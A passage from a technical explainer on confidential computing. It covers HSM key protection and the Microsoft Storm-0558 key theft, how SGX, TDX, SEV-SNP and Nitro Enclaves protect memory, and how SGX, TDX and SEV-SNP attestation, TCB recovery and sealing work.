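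Ledger examined only one model and cautions that security may vary a lot between vendors, and even between models from the same vendor. It also notes that outside teams rarely test HSMs, because the devices are expensive and are kept in secure locations. A lack of published attacks on an HSM is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

### Valid credentials and the Microsoft signing key

An attacker with a valid login can get signatures without any of these flaws, but stealing the key itself makes much more possible, as a theft from Microsoft shows. When someone signs in to an online service, the login system issues a signed token that other systems accept as proof of the person's identity. In 2023 a China-based hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to forge such tokens and read other people's email. The group got into accounts at 22 organisations, including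 several US federal agencies, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally traced the key theft to April 2021, when a signing system crashed and left a crash dump, a saved copy of the program's memory. By that account, the dump contained the key, staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and the attackers later got in through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key leave the signing environment and that the attackers reached it through the engineer's account. Microsoft has no logs showing the theft, because of its log retention policies.

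On either account, the key had been somewhere software could copy it. If the key had been non-extractable and held in an HSM, a dump of the signing program's memory would not have contained it. The attackers would have had to keep their access to the signing service and request each forged token from it, instead of making tokens on their own machines.

Microsoft's systems also had weaknesses that an HSM would not have fixed. The stolen key was for consumer accounts and should not have worked for business email. The mail system's developers had assumed that a shared library checked which accounts a key was valid for, but the library checked only the signature. Microsoft also did not automatically rotate its consumer signing keys, a weakness that the US Cyber Safety Review Board raised in its report on the attack.

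In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it now generates, stores and automatically rotates its token signing keys in Azure Managed HSM, both for consumer accounts and for Entra ID, its login system for organisations. By April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), it had also moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential VMs and was doing the same for Entra ID. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative*, which summarises a November 2025 report, reports that about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines had moved.

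The HSM prevents the signing key from being copied, but anyone who controls the signing service can still use the HSM to sign forged tokens. Running the service in a confidential VM makes it harder for an attacker on the host to read the service's memory or steal its HSM credential. It does not help if a bug in the service lets an outsider request a token for someone else's account.

### Limits, approvals and logs

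Even when an attacker can request signatures, the owner can still limit how many the HSM makes and who must approve them. A rate limit suits a key with a small, steady workload. A company that publishes two releases a day could allow ten signatures a day, and such a limit inside the device would have extended Roche's five-minute recording session to 20 days. But an attacker needs only one signature to pass off malware as a genuine release. A large login service signs so many tokens that any workable limit would still allow forgeries.

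Quorum approval requires several people to agree before the HSM performs an operation, so one stolen credential is no longer enough. This is practical for software releases and for changes to a key's permissions, but not for login tokens, which users expect within about a second. The approvers also have to know what they are approving. The HSM receives only a hash, and if a compromised build server supplies both the malware and the hash on the approvers' screens, everything will appear to match. An approver can check more reliably by building the release on a separate machine and comparing the hashes, provided the same source code always produces an identical file.

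Comparing the HSM's log with the application's records can reveal unexplained signatures, as in the code-signing example. But an intruder in the application may be able to add false records, so the company should store copies where the application cannot change them and keep them long enough to investigate misuse discovered later. Microsoft now requires its services to retain security logs for at least two years. Even under that rule, logs from April 2021 could have been deleted before Microsoft disclosed the forged tokens in July 2023.

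## How SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP isolate code and memory

A TEE can give three separate guarantees about the memory it protects. *Confidentiality* means outsiders cannot read the data. *Integrity* means they cannot change it undetected. *Freshness* means a read returns the latest value written, not an older one.

Freshness means that a read returns the most recently written data. Suppose a program in a TEE stores an account balance of €500 and later overwrites it with €20. An attacker who copied the encrypted €500 balance can put it back without being able to read it. A check that only detects forgeries will accept the old balance because the processor encrypted it. The program may then pay out money that the account no longer holds.

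Intel and AMD designed TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX to give all three guarantees against a host attacker. They promise much less against a physical attacker, and only the early version of SGX offered all three guarantees against physical attacks. None of these technologies guarantees availability, since whoever runs the machine can switch it off.

### How an enclave runs

An SGX enclave occupies part of an ordinary program's address space. To build one, the operating system sets aside pages in the Enclave Page Cache, a region of memory reserved for enclaves. Special processor instructions copy the enclave's code and data into those pages and add them to its measurement. After loading, memory access controls restrict what outside software can reach, according to Intel's developer manual. The code and data start out in ordinary memory, where the host can read them, so developers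 must not build secrets into an enclave. The owner sends the secrets after checking the enclave by remote attestation.

For each page in the cache, the processor records the enclave that owns it, the kinds of access allowed and the virtual address where it must appear. The operating system therefore can't read an enclave's pages or swap two of them to change how the code behaves. Enclave code can still read and write the rest of its program's memory. This makes it easy to pass data in and out, but carelessly written code can also put a secret where the host can read it.

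A program enters its enclave through an instruction that jumps to an entry point chosen by the developer. This prevents the operating system from starting the code halfway through, for example just after a password check. If an interrupt arrives while the enclave is running, the processor saves the registers in enclave memory and clears them before the operating system takes over.

The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and how much memory it gets. It also handles files and network connections. An enclave cannot make system calls, so it must request these services through the outer program and treat every result as possibly false. When the operating system moves enclave pages to disk, the processor encrypts them and tracks their versions, so an older copy will not load. But the operating system also manages the page tables, so it can observe which pages an enclave uses,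 and some side-channel attacks rely on this.

### The integrity tree

All of these designs keep data in plaintext inside the processor and encrypt it before it goes out to memory. Early SGX did this with a hardware unit called the Memory Encryption Engine, described in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016). The engine kept a counter for each small block of memory and increased it with every write. An authentication tag tied the data to its counter, so an old copy of the data no longer matched.

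The processor had no room for all those counters, so most of them were in memory with the data, where an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. A structure called an integrity tree guarded against this. A second layer of counters protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a small root inside the processor. To replay a single block, an attacker would also have had to change the root, which can't be reached from outside the chip.

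The tree takes up memory, and checking one read can require several more reads. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel dropped it when bringing SGX to large servers. Each extra layer multiplies the protected memory by eight, so the tree would have needed four more layers to go from 128 MB to 512 GB, a factor of 4,096 (8⁴). Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access. An Intel support page lists a limit of 512 GB of enclave memory per processor for this newer version, called Scalable SGX, compared with 256 MB before.

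The tree had also blocked a software attack called aliasing, in which the host configures a second address for the same physical memory to get around the access checks. Scalable SGX replaces this protection with one bit per 64-byte line of memory, which records whether protected code wrote the line. The bit is stored in the space that server memory has for error correction. If ordinary software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Trusted firmware also checks at boot that no two addresses inside the protected region overlap.

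With these measures, Johnson and colleagues rate Scalable SGX as providing confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Against physical attacks, they rate it as providing only confidentiality, and only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once and not while it is changing.

Intel did keep replay protection on the link between processors in the same server. It adds much less overhead there, because each end of the link only has to keep a running count of messages, while memory needs a separate count for every block.

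### What repeated ciphertext reveals

The restriction to seeing the data once comes from AES-XTS, the encryption mode that replaced the old engine. It encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes:

`C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T`

Here *P* is the plaintext, *C* is the ciphertext, *E* is AES encryption under a secret key, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The "tweak" *T* is a secret value computed from the block's physical address, so the same plaintext gives different ciphertexts at different addresses. The encryption is deterministic because nothing in the formula changes over time, so under one key, the same plaintext at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

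Suppose a program uses one block to store a yes-or-no answer, as 1 or 0 followed by zeros, and an attacker watches the block through four writes. (The ciphertexts are invented and shortened.)

| Write | Value, hidden from the attacker | Ciphertext the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `8f21…` |
| 2 | 1 | `c40b…` |
| 3 | 1 | `c40b…` |
| 4 | 0 | `8f21…` |

The attacker can tell that the first and fourth values are equal, as are the second and third. If the attacker also knows that the program always starts with 0, they can work out that the whole sequence is 0, 1, 1, 0 without breaking AES or learning the key.

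Cryptographic code can leak in the same way. *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Effects of Ciphertext Visibility Under AMD SEV*, from AMD (2022), gives the example of a loop used in ECDSA signing. In each round, one bit of the secret nonce determines whether the program swaps two values in memory. An attacker who sees whether the two ciphertexts change learns that bit. From the full nonce, the attacker can calculate the private key, as in the attack on Infineon's chips.

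Software can reduce the leak. A program can store an 8-byte secret next to an 8-byte counter that changes with every write, so the ciphertext of the block never repeats. For the signing loop, AMD recommends writing the results to a new location each time, whether or not the values were swapped. Alignment also matters, because if one byte of a secret falls into a block whose other bytes stay the same, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts. These fixes take extra memory or time, and developers have to find every place that needs them.

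Early SGX prevented repeated ciphertexts by mixing a counter into every write, but the hardware had to store those counters and protect them from rollback, which required an integrity tree. Intel saved memory and bandwidth by choosing AES-XTS, which needs no extra storage because the ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. In exchange, it gave up freshness and ciphertexts that change with every write. AMD's memory encryption has the same two limits.

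Researchers have tried to reduce the integrity tree's overhead for large memories. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes its own design, describes an earlier system called Penglai that keeps parts of the tree in a separate protected memory. Reads are slow when they need a part that isn't stored there.

### From SEV to SEV-SNP

AMD's first version, SEV, gave each virtual machine its own memory encryption key. The AMD secure processor, a separate processor on the same chip, generates the keys and loads them into the memory controller, where the hypervisor cannot read them. But whenever a virtual machine paused, the CPU saved the machine's registers in plaintext. A hypervisor could interrupt a virtual machine while it was encrypting data and might find the key it was using in the saved registers.

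SEV-ES encrypts the saved registers of a paused virtual machine, so the hypervisor can no longer read them to determine what the guest needs. Instead, the guest writes a request to a page of memory that both can read, includes only the values the hypervisor needs, and checks the reply before using it.

The hypervisor could still tamper with memory it could not read. In its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) describes the hypervisor in the threat model for the two earlier versions as benign but vulnerable. SEV-SNP assumes a malicious one and is designed to stop four kinds of tampering:

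- *replay*, putting back an old copy of a page
- *corruption*, overwriting a page with junk
- *aliasing*, mapping two of the guest's pages to the same physical page
- *remapping*, switching the physical page behind one of the guest's addresses

AMD's rule is that a virtual machine reading a private page must get the value it last wrote there or an exception. The reverse map table (RMP) enforces most of this. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, so a server with 1 TB of memory needs about 4 GB for the table. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, follow a memory access through the check. When a guest reads from its own address A:

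1. The guest's page tables translate the program's virtual address into A and mark the page as private.
2. The hypervisor's page tables translate A into a physical location, X.
3. The processor looks up X in the RMP. The entry must show that the page belongs to this guest, that it should appear at A, that the guest has accepted it, and that the code now running may read it.
4. If everything matches, the memory controller decrypts the data with the guest's key. Otherwise the processor raises an exception.

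The processor caches the result, so it doesn't repeat the full lookup for every access.

Suppose the hypervisor now changes its page tables so that A maps to a different page, Y. It can create an RMP entry assigning Y to the guest at address A, but the instruction for this always marks the page as not yet accepted. The guest's next read therefore causes an exception for an address it has already accepted, which should only happen if the hypervisor is misbehaving. The guest should then stop. If it accepted A again, the hypervisor could switch A back and forth between X and Y, so the guarantee depends partly on the guest's operating system refusing to do this.

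The processor also checks the hypervisor's writes against the RMP and blocks any write to a guest's private page. SEV-SNP thus provides freshness against software, because the host cannot put old data back. But the memory holds no counters, so old data restored by someone who bypasses the processor would go undetected. AMD puts attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports such an attack on both AMD and Intel servers. The RMP itself is in ordinary memory and has to be set up correctly at boot. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) shows that this setup can be corrupted using software alone.

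### Privilege levels and ciphertext hiding

SEV-SNP also lets a virtual machine protect some of its code from the rest. It has four privilege levels, numbered 0 (the most powerful) to 3, and each RMP entry lists what each level may do with the page. Code at one level can grant permissions only to less privileged levels, and only permissions it has itself.

A cloud customer might run a small security module at level 0 and the main operating system at level 2. The module could provide a software TPM, and an intruder who took over the operating system could not read the TPM's keys. The module also has to accept new memory pages on the operating system's behalf, because only level 0 can do that. In simpler setups the operating system runs at level 0, without this extra protection.

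The RMP does not check the hypervisor's reads of a guest's private pages, because AMD's designers relied on encryption to protect them. A malicious hypervisor could therefore collect ciphertexts and look for repeats, as in the example above, without physical access to the machine. AMD's current processors offer *ciphertext hiding*, which stops the memory controller from giving a guest's ciphertext to anyone else. A guest can refuse to start without it, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. Ciphertext hiding does not protect against someone reading the memory bus directly. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers extracted keys this way from SEV-SNP machines with ciphertext hiding turned on.

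### The TDX module

Intel's TDX also protects whole virtual machines, but it relies more on software. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs on the main processor in a special mode, between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. The hypervisor still allocates memory and schedules each VM, but it has to call the module to carry out these operations. When a confidential VM pauses, control goes first to the module, which passes the hypervisor only the information it needs.

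*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how the module manages memory. Each confidential VM has two sets of page tables that translate its addresses into physical ones. One set covers memory shared with the hypervisor, and the other, the secure page tables, covers private memory and can be changed only by the module. The module also records the owner, type and size of every physical page so that it doesn't assign the same page to two VMs. AMD instead lets the hypervisor manage the page tables for private memory too, and checks the resulting translations against the RMP.

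Each confidential VM has its own memory key, which the processor selects using a number in the upper bits of the physical address. The processor raises an exception if software outside TDX tries to use a number reserved for confidential VMs.

TDX has two modes for detecting changes to memory. The default, *logical integrity*, uses an ownership bit for each 64-byte line, much like Scalable SGX. If the hypervisor reads a private line, it gets a fixed value, so TDX had a form of ciphertext hiding from the start. The hypervisor can overwrite a private line, but the write clears the bit, and the module shuts down the confidential VM when it next reads that line. A malicious hypervisor can therefore destroy a VM, which it could do anyway, but cannot secretly change the VM's data.

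*Cryptographic integrity* adds a 28-bit authentication tag to each line. It can detect changes that bypass the processor's normal write path, such as those caused by Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. A random change has about a one in 268 million chance of matching the tag. But an attacker on the memory bus can restore an old line and its old tag together, and the pair will pass. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) therefore lists no replay protection against physical attacks in either mode, and only partial integrity in the stronger one. The tag also takes up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. Intel states elsewhere that the stronger mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores.

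The TDX module, which is part of the TCB, grew by 34,862 lines of code between versions 1.0 and 1.5, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026). The additions include support for moving a running confidential VM to another server, so the module must now also protect the VM's memory in transit. The TCB also includes MCHECK, an Intel component that checks the machine's configuration before TDX starts. Google's reviewers did not have access to MCHECK's source code, even though they worked with Intel on the assessment. TDX also depends on SGX, because an SGX enclave signs TDX's attestation quotes.

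### AWS Nitro Enclaves

AWS isolates Nitro Enclaves with its own hypervisor and hardware. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes each enclave as an isolated virtual machine with dedicated resources, no permanent storage and no network access. A customer creates the enclave from part of a rented server, and the server and enclave communicate over a local channel. An intruder with full control of the customer's server cannot read the enclave's memory.

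Whether Nitro Enclaves count as a TEE under the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition depends on who the outsiders are. They provide the required isolation from the customer's own administrators and from an intruder in the customer's application, but not from AWS, which controls the hypervisor and could change it to read the enclave. AWS also signs the enclave's attestation, so no independent company vouches for it.

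SEV-SNP and TDX do not completely exclude the provider either. Asad and colleagues point out that the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building and the machines. SEV-SNP protects against the company's software but relies on the company not to attack the hardware. Still, a dishonest provider would need a design flaw or physical access to a particular server to break into an SEV-SNP machine, whereas AWS could break into a Nitro Enclave with a software update.

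### The designs compared

SGX is still available on Intel's Xeon server processors, and Intel's 2026 paper covers it from the third Xeon Scalable generation onwards. The dates below for AMD's processors come from Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*.

Each of the three guarantee columns has two answers, the first for an attacker using the host's software and the second for a physical attacker on the memory bus. "Partial" means that the encryption protects data an attacker sees once, for example by removing a memory module, but can leak information to an attacker who keeps watching.

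| Design | Unit protected | TCB, besides the processor | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Part of a program | Intel's own enclaves, the enclave's code | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Older consumer chips and small servers |
| Scalable SGX | Part of a program | As above, plus Intel's boot-time checks | Yes / partial | Yes / no | Yes / no | Xeon servers, from the third Scalable generation |
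| SEV-ES | Virtual machine | Secure processor firmware, guest system | Partial / partial | No / no | No / no | EPYC servers since 2017; superseded by SEV-SNP |
| SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Secure processor firmware, guest system | Yes with ciphertext hiding, otherwise partial / partial | Yes / no | Yes / no | EPYC servers, from the third generation (2021) |
| TDX, logical integrity | Virtual machine | TDX module and its loaders, MCHECK, Intel's signing enclave, guest system | Yes / partial | Yes / no | Yes / no | Recent Xeon servers |
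| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Virtual machine | As above | Yes / partial | Yes / partial | Yes / no | Fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 with performance cores |
| Nitro Enclaves | Virtual machine | AWS's hypervisor and hardware, the enclave's code | Not against AWS | Not against AWS | Not against AWS | AWS only |

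## How Intel SGX attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone who rents a server check whether an enclave is answering, or an ordinary program imitating one, before they send any secrets. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved. The *attester*, the machine that has to prove something about itself, produces *evidence*, such as a signed measurement. The *verifier* checks the evidence using reference values and the manufacturer's certificates. The *relying party* acts on the result, for example by releasing a decryption key.

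A typical exchange starts when the relying party sends a nonce, here a random number it has never used before. The attester includes the nonce in its evidence and signs the evidence. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce, the measurement and the firmware version, and the relying party then decides what to do. As in a TPM quote, the nonce prevents an intruder from replaying old evidence.

The verifier may be a library inside the relying party's own program or a separate service. There are two common ways to use a separate service. In the *background-check model*, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and then presents the signed result to any number of relying parties. This avoids repeated checks, but the machine may have changed since the verifier signed the result.

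As Unmitigated Risk points out, a customer whose cloud provider both runs the TEE and verifies its attestation still has to trust that provider.

### What identifies an enclave

SGX evidence describes a single enclave and the processor it runs on. In the reference manual for its attestation software, Intel (2025) tells verifiers to check the fields below.

| Field | Contents | What the verifier looks for |
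|---|---|---|
| MRENCLAVE | Hash of the enclave's code and data as loaded | The hash of a build it has judged good |
| MRSIGNER | Hash of the public key belonging to the enclave's publisher | A publisher it trusts |
| Product ID | A number that distinguishes one publisher's enclaves | The expected product |
| SVN | A counter that the publisher raises with each security fix | At least a chosen minimum |
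| Debug flag | Whether a debugger may read the enclave's memory | Off |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the enclave fills in itself | The nonce, the enclave's public key, or a hash of both |

A verifier can identify an enclave strictly, by its MRENCLAVE, or loosely, by its MRSIGNER and product ID. Any change to the code changes MRENCLAVE, so a strict verifier needs a new reference value for every release. A loose verifier accepts new releases automatically but also accepts any other enclave the publisher signs under that product ID.

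MRENCLAVE is the right check for a user who wants protection from the publisher, since a dishonest publisher could sign a malicious version of the enclave. MRSIGNER suits a company that checks its own enclaves, as long as it guards the signing key well, for example in an HSM.

A verifier that identifies an enclave by its signer rather than its exact code also needs to check for a minimum security version number (SVN). Suppose version 2 of an enclave leaks keys and version 3 fixes the bug. The host can keep a copy of version 2 and start it at any time, and its signature will still be valid. If the publisher raised the SVN with the fix, the verifier can reject the old version.

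The verifier must check the debug flag separately because MRENCLAVE doesn't cover it. A host can load the right code in debug mode and read the enclave's memory.

Intel's verification library confirms that a genuine enclave produced the evidence, but leaves all these identity checks to the caller. An attacker with an SGX server can write an enclave that publishes every secret it receives, and its evidence will still pass the library's verification.

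### From a local report to a quote

SGX attestation begins with a step that works only inside one machine. An enclave requests a *report* from the processor, a 384-byte structure containing the fields in the table and the processor's own security version. The request specifies a target, which is another enclave on the same machine. The processor adds an authentication tag to the report, using a key derived from the target's identity and a secret in the chip.

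The target enclave can ask the processor for the same key and recompute the tag. Other enclaves and the operating system cannot get that key. If the tags match, the target knows that the processor it runs on produced the report and that the report has not been changed since. Intel calls this *local attestation*.

A remote phone can't make this check because it doesn't have the key, and anyone given the key could also forge tags. SGX machines therefore run a *quoting enclave*, written and signed by Intel. It receives the application enclave's report, checks the tag and signs the report with a private key called the attestation key. The signed result is a *quote*, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

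The phone must now check that the public key belongs to a real quoting enclave on a real Intel processor. Intel has provided two ways to do this.

### EPID and Intel's online service

SGX attestation originally used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme. Intel gave each processor its own signing key belonging to a group. A verifier could confirm that a member of a valid group had produced a signature, but not which member. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), Intel chose this design to protect users' privacy. SGX was then a feature of personal computers, and an ordinary signature key would have given every online service a permanent identifier for the user's machine.

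Verifiers sent EPID quotes to an attestation service that Intel ran online. This was simple for verifiers but awkward for data centres. Intel's 2019 *Orientation Guide* lists several kinds of customer that the service did not suit. Some ran servers without internet access, and some did not want an outside company making their trust decisions. Those running peer-to-peer networks did not want to depend on a single point of verification. Other customers had rules that conflicted with EPID's anonymity, since data centre operators usually want to know which of their servers is answering.

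Intel left EPID out of its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors and their successors, saying that data-centre customers had moved to the newer scheme for more control. It closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025. By then, many of the products that relied on the service were no longer supported, and newer products worked only with the replacement. An old PC that supports only EPID can still run enclaves, but it can no longer use Intel's service to prove this to anyone else.

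### DCAP and the certificate chain

The replacement, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), is now the only type of remote attestation that SGX supports. It uses ordinary ECDSA signatures and certificates, so a customer can check quotes without contacting Intel each time.

DCAP adds another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave. This is the only software that can derive the machine's *provisioning certification key* (PCK), which comes from secrets fused into the processor. The machine produces a quote as follows:

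1. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key pair.
2. It asks the processor for a report about itself and puts a hash of the new public key in the report data.
3. The provisioning certification enclave signs that report with the PCK.
4. When an application enclave wants a quote, it obtains a report with the quoting enclave as the target.
5. The quoting enclave checks the report's tag and signs the report with the attestation key.

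The machine can complete the first three steps in advance and reuse the result for many quotes. Each quote contains both reports and both signatures, and usually the PCK's certificate chain as well. The verifier follows the chain from a root certificate that it already has:

`Intel root → intermediate authority → PCK → attestation key → application enclave's report`

Intel can issue the PCK certificate without receiving the private key from the machine. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that each processor has its own root provisioning key and Intel keeps a copy to support attestation. Anyone who stole Intel's copies could presumably derive the PCKs and impersonate the processors. For servers with several processors, the owner can choose a form of registration in which Intel discards the platform's root keys as soon as it has derived the PCK. This leaves Intel with fewer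 secrets to protect, though the owner still has to trust Intel to delete them.

A verifier also needs some current information, which Intel signs and publishes:

- revocation lists, which name PCK certificates that are no longer valid
- *TCB information*, which lists the security versions for each processor model and their status
- the identity of the genuine quoting enclave, including its acceptable SVNs

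A data centre can download all of this in advance and keep it on a local server. The host could supply an old copy but could not forge one, and the copies expire. In a sample from Intel's documentation, the TCB information is due for replacement after 30 days. A verifier can also reject anything Intel issued before a chosen date.

DCAP does not provide EPID's anonymity. The PCK is specific to one processor or server, and Intel's quotes also carry an identifier that stays the same for a given quoting enclave and machine. Two services that compare quotes can therefore tell when they come from the same machine. This is rarely a problem for a rented server and can be useful, for instance to a customer who accepts only known machines.

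If the relying party is itself an enclave, it can't trust a verification library that runs outside it on the same host. Intel therefore provides a quote verification enclave, which checks the quote and returns the result with a local report. The relying enclave uses this report to confirm that the host hasn't changed the result.

### TCB recovery

Intel can often fix a flaw in SGX with new microcode or firmware. Verifiers then need to distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones, which Intel handles through a procedure called *trusted computing base (TCB) recovery*. The fix raises a security version number (SVN), and Intel publishes new TCB information that marks the previous version as out of date.

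A compromised machine with old microcode can't report the higher SVN, because the PCK depends on the SVNs as well as on the processor, and the machine can't derive the new version's key. If an attacker uses the flaw to steal the old PCK, that key's certificate still states the old SVNs. This defence does not help if someone steals the key from a fully patched machine, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues did in *TEE.fail* using equipment attached to the memory bus.

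The certificate lists SVNs for up to 16 platform components and one for the provisioning certification enclave. The TCB information lists levels, newest first, each with its own set of SVNs and a status. The verifier goes down the list until it finds a level where every SVN in the certificate is at least as high as the listed one, and uses that level's status. One outdated component is therefore enough to give the machine a lower level.

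Intel's sample has two levels with the same component numbers. The first requires version 11 or later of the provisioning certification enclave and has the status "UpToDate", while the second requires version 5 or later and has the status "OutOfDate". A machine with the right component numbers but version 9 matches only the second level, so it is out of date. With version 4 it would match neither, and the verifier would treat it as unsupported.

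The meanings below follow Intel's descriptions of the status values, and the last column suggests a cautious response.

| Status | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Fully patched, and no known advisory applies | Accept |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Fully patched, but the enclave's own code also needs a mitigation | Accept only builds known to include it |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Fully patched, but a hardware setting may leave it exposed | Read the advisory and decide |
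| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | Apply both checks |
| OutOfDate | The latest recovery's updates are missing | Accept for a short grace period at most |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | Updates are missing and a setting needs attention | As above, after reading the advisory |
| Revoked | Intel has revoked the key or the platform | Reject |

A well-maintained server may never reach "UpToDate". Several advisories concern hyper-threading, which lets two programs run on one processor core at once, and a machine with hyper-threading on gets "ConfigurationNeeded" even with every patch installed. "SWHardeningNeeded" is harder to interpret, because the verifier can't determine from Intel's data whether a particular enclave contains the mitigation. It has to check this using the enclave's MRENCLAVE or SVN. It can look up the advisory numbers that come with the status to see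 which flaws are involved.

Cloud providers need time to patch their fleets, so strict enforcement on the day of disclosure would lock out many honest users. Intel therefore publishes each update twice. A verifier that requests "early" data usually gets the new levels on the day Intel discloses the flaws, while one that requests "standard" data, or doesn't specify, usually gets them 12 months later. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the recovery of 10 February 2026, which concerned only TDX, enters the standard data on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier using the defaults can rate as up to date a machine that lacks fixes for publicly known flaws.

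A better policy is to request the early data and set an explicit grace period. An example in the documentation for Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after the date of its TCB level. A verifier can also request the data for a particular recovery between the early and standard ones, or refuse machines affected by specific advisories. Refusing machines by advisory was unreliable for a while because, in two of the recoveries, Intel's library could omit advisories about the TDX module, although it reported the overall status correctly. Intel fixed this in a release in late 2025.

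Recovery stops for a processor when Intel stops supporting it. From the next recovery after that date, the TCB information no longer gives that processor a positive result, because Intel no longer assesses it for new flaws.

### Sealing

An enclave's memory disappears when the enclave stops or the machine restarts. To keep data, the enclave encrypts it and gives it to the host to store, which is called *sealing*. The enclave doesn't have to store the key, because it can ask the processor to derive the same key again later:

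`sealing key = F(chip secret, enclave identity, SVNs, random value)`

*F* is a one-way function, and the random value can be stored next to the encrypted data. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* explains that the chip secret is a second root key, separate from the one for attestation. The same enclave on the same processor gets the same key each time, and changing either one changes the key.

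The developer again chooses between strict and loose identity. If the sealing key depends on MRENCLAVE, only the identical build can open the data, so an update has to include a way to transfer it. If the key depends on MRSIGNER and the product ID, later versions from the same publisher can open the data too. Each version can request keys for its own SVN and lower ones, but not for higher ones, so a vulnerable old release can't read anything its successor seals under a higher SVN. It can still read files sealed before the update if the host kept copies, so the owner may have to replace the secrets in them.

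Sealing provides confidentiality and integrity but not freshness, so the host could return an old sealed file, such as one with the earlier €500 balance. To detect this, the enclave needs a counter or record that the host can't roll back, usually on another system. Sealed data is also lost if the processor fails. Many services therefore encrypt the main copy of their data with a key held elsewhere and use remote attestation to obtain that key after each restart.

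### TDX quotes

Intel reused most of SGX's attestation system for TDX. A confidential VM requests a report through the TDX module, and a quoting enclave on the same server checks the report and signs it. Chuang and colleagues note that SGX and TDX attestation depend on the same provisioning certification enclave. A TDX machine therefore has an SGX PCK certificate, and stealing its PCK undermines both technologies.

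A TDX report has different fields from an SGX report. It has one measurement of the VM's initial contents and four registers that software can extend while the VM boots and runs, much like the PCRs in a TPM. The verifier compares the SGX component versions, as it does for SGX, and then the versions of TDX's own components, including the TDX module. A server with the newest TDX module can still be out of date if its microcode is old.

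### Example: Signal's contact discovery

When someone installs the messaging app Signal, it looks up which of their phone contacts also use it. Signal runs this lookup in an SGX enclave because the operator or an intruder could copy phone numbers uploaded to an ordinary server. Unmitigated Risk cites this as an example of what confidential computing does well.

The following simplified steps apply DCAP to a service like this. The phone is both verifier and relying party. The app already contains Intel's root certificate and the expected MRENCLAVE. Outsiders can check the MRENCLAVE if the enclave's source code is public and always compiles to an identical file.

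1. The phone connects to the server and sends a nonce.
2. The enclave generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key and the nonce in its report data.
3. The processor produces the report, and the quoting enclave turns it into a quote. The server sends the phone the quote, the enclave's public key and Intel's current signed data.
4. The phone follows the signatures from Intel's root certificate to the enclave's report. It checks the revocation lists, the quoting enclave's identity and the machine's TCB status.
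5. It compares MRENCLAVE with the value in the app, makes sure that the debug flag is off, and recomputes the hash in the report data.
6. If everything matches, the phone uses the enclave's public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the numbers through it.
7. The enclave looks up the numbers and returns the matches over the same connection.

Suppose an intruder controls the server. If they modify the enclave to save every address book, MRENCLAVE changes and the phone disconnects. If they run the right enclave but give the phone their own public key, the key doesn't match the hash in the report data. They can relay the encrypted messages but can't read them, because only the enclave has the private key.

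The phone has to check MRENCLAVE here rather than MRSIGNER, because Signal could sign a new enclave that saves the numbers, and that enclave would pass an MRSIGNER check. But Signal also writes the app, so an update could change the expected value or skip the check. Protection against Signal therefore depends on outsiders inspecting both the app and the enclave.

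## How AMD SEV-SNP attestation works

The AMD secure processor measures each confidential VM as the hypervisor builds it, and later signs the VM's attestation reports itself. SEV-SNP therefore doesn't need an equivalent of SGX's quoting enclave, which turns a local report into one that outsiders can check.

### The launch measurement

The hypervisor hands a new VM's initial memory to the secure processor one page at a time. Asad and colleagues explain how each page updates the measurement, which in simplified form is:

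`new digest = SHA-384(old digest || SHA-384(page contents) || address || page type || permissions)`

Like the value of a TPM register, the final digest depends on the order of the steps. Loading the same code at a different address also changes it. A typical launch measures the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, a small start-up file system and the initial state of the processor's registers. The measurement does not cover files that the VM reads from disk later.

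The *secrets page* contributes only its address to the measurement. The secure processor fills this page with new keys for every VM, so including its contents would change the measurement at every launch. The VM uses these keys to communicate with the secure processor.
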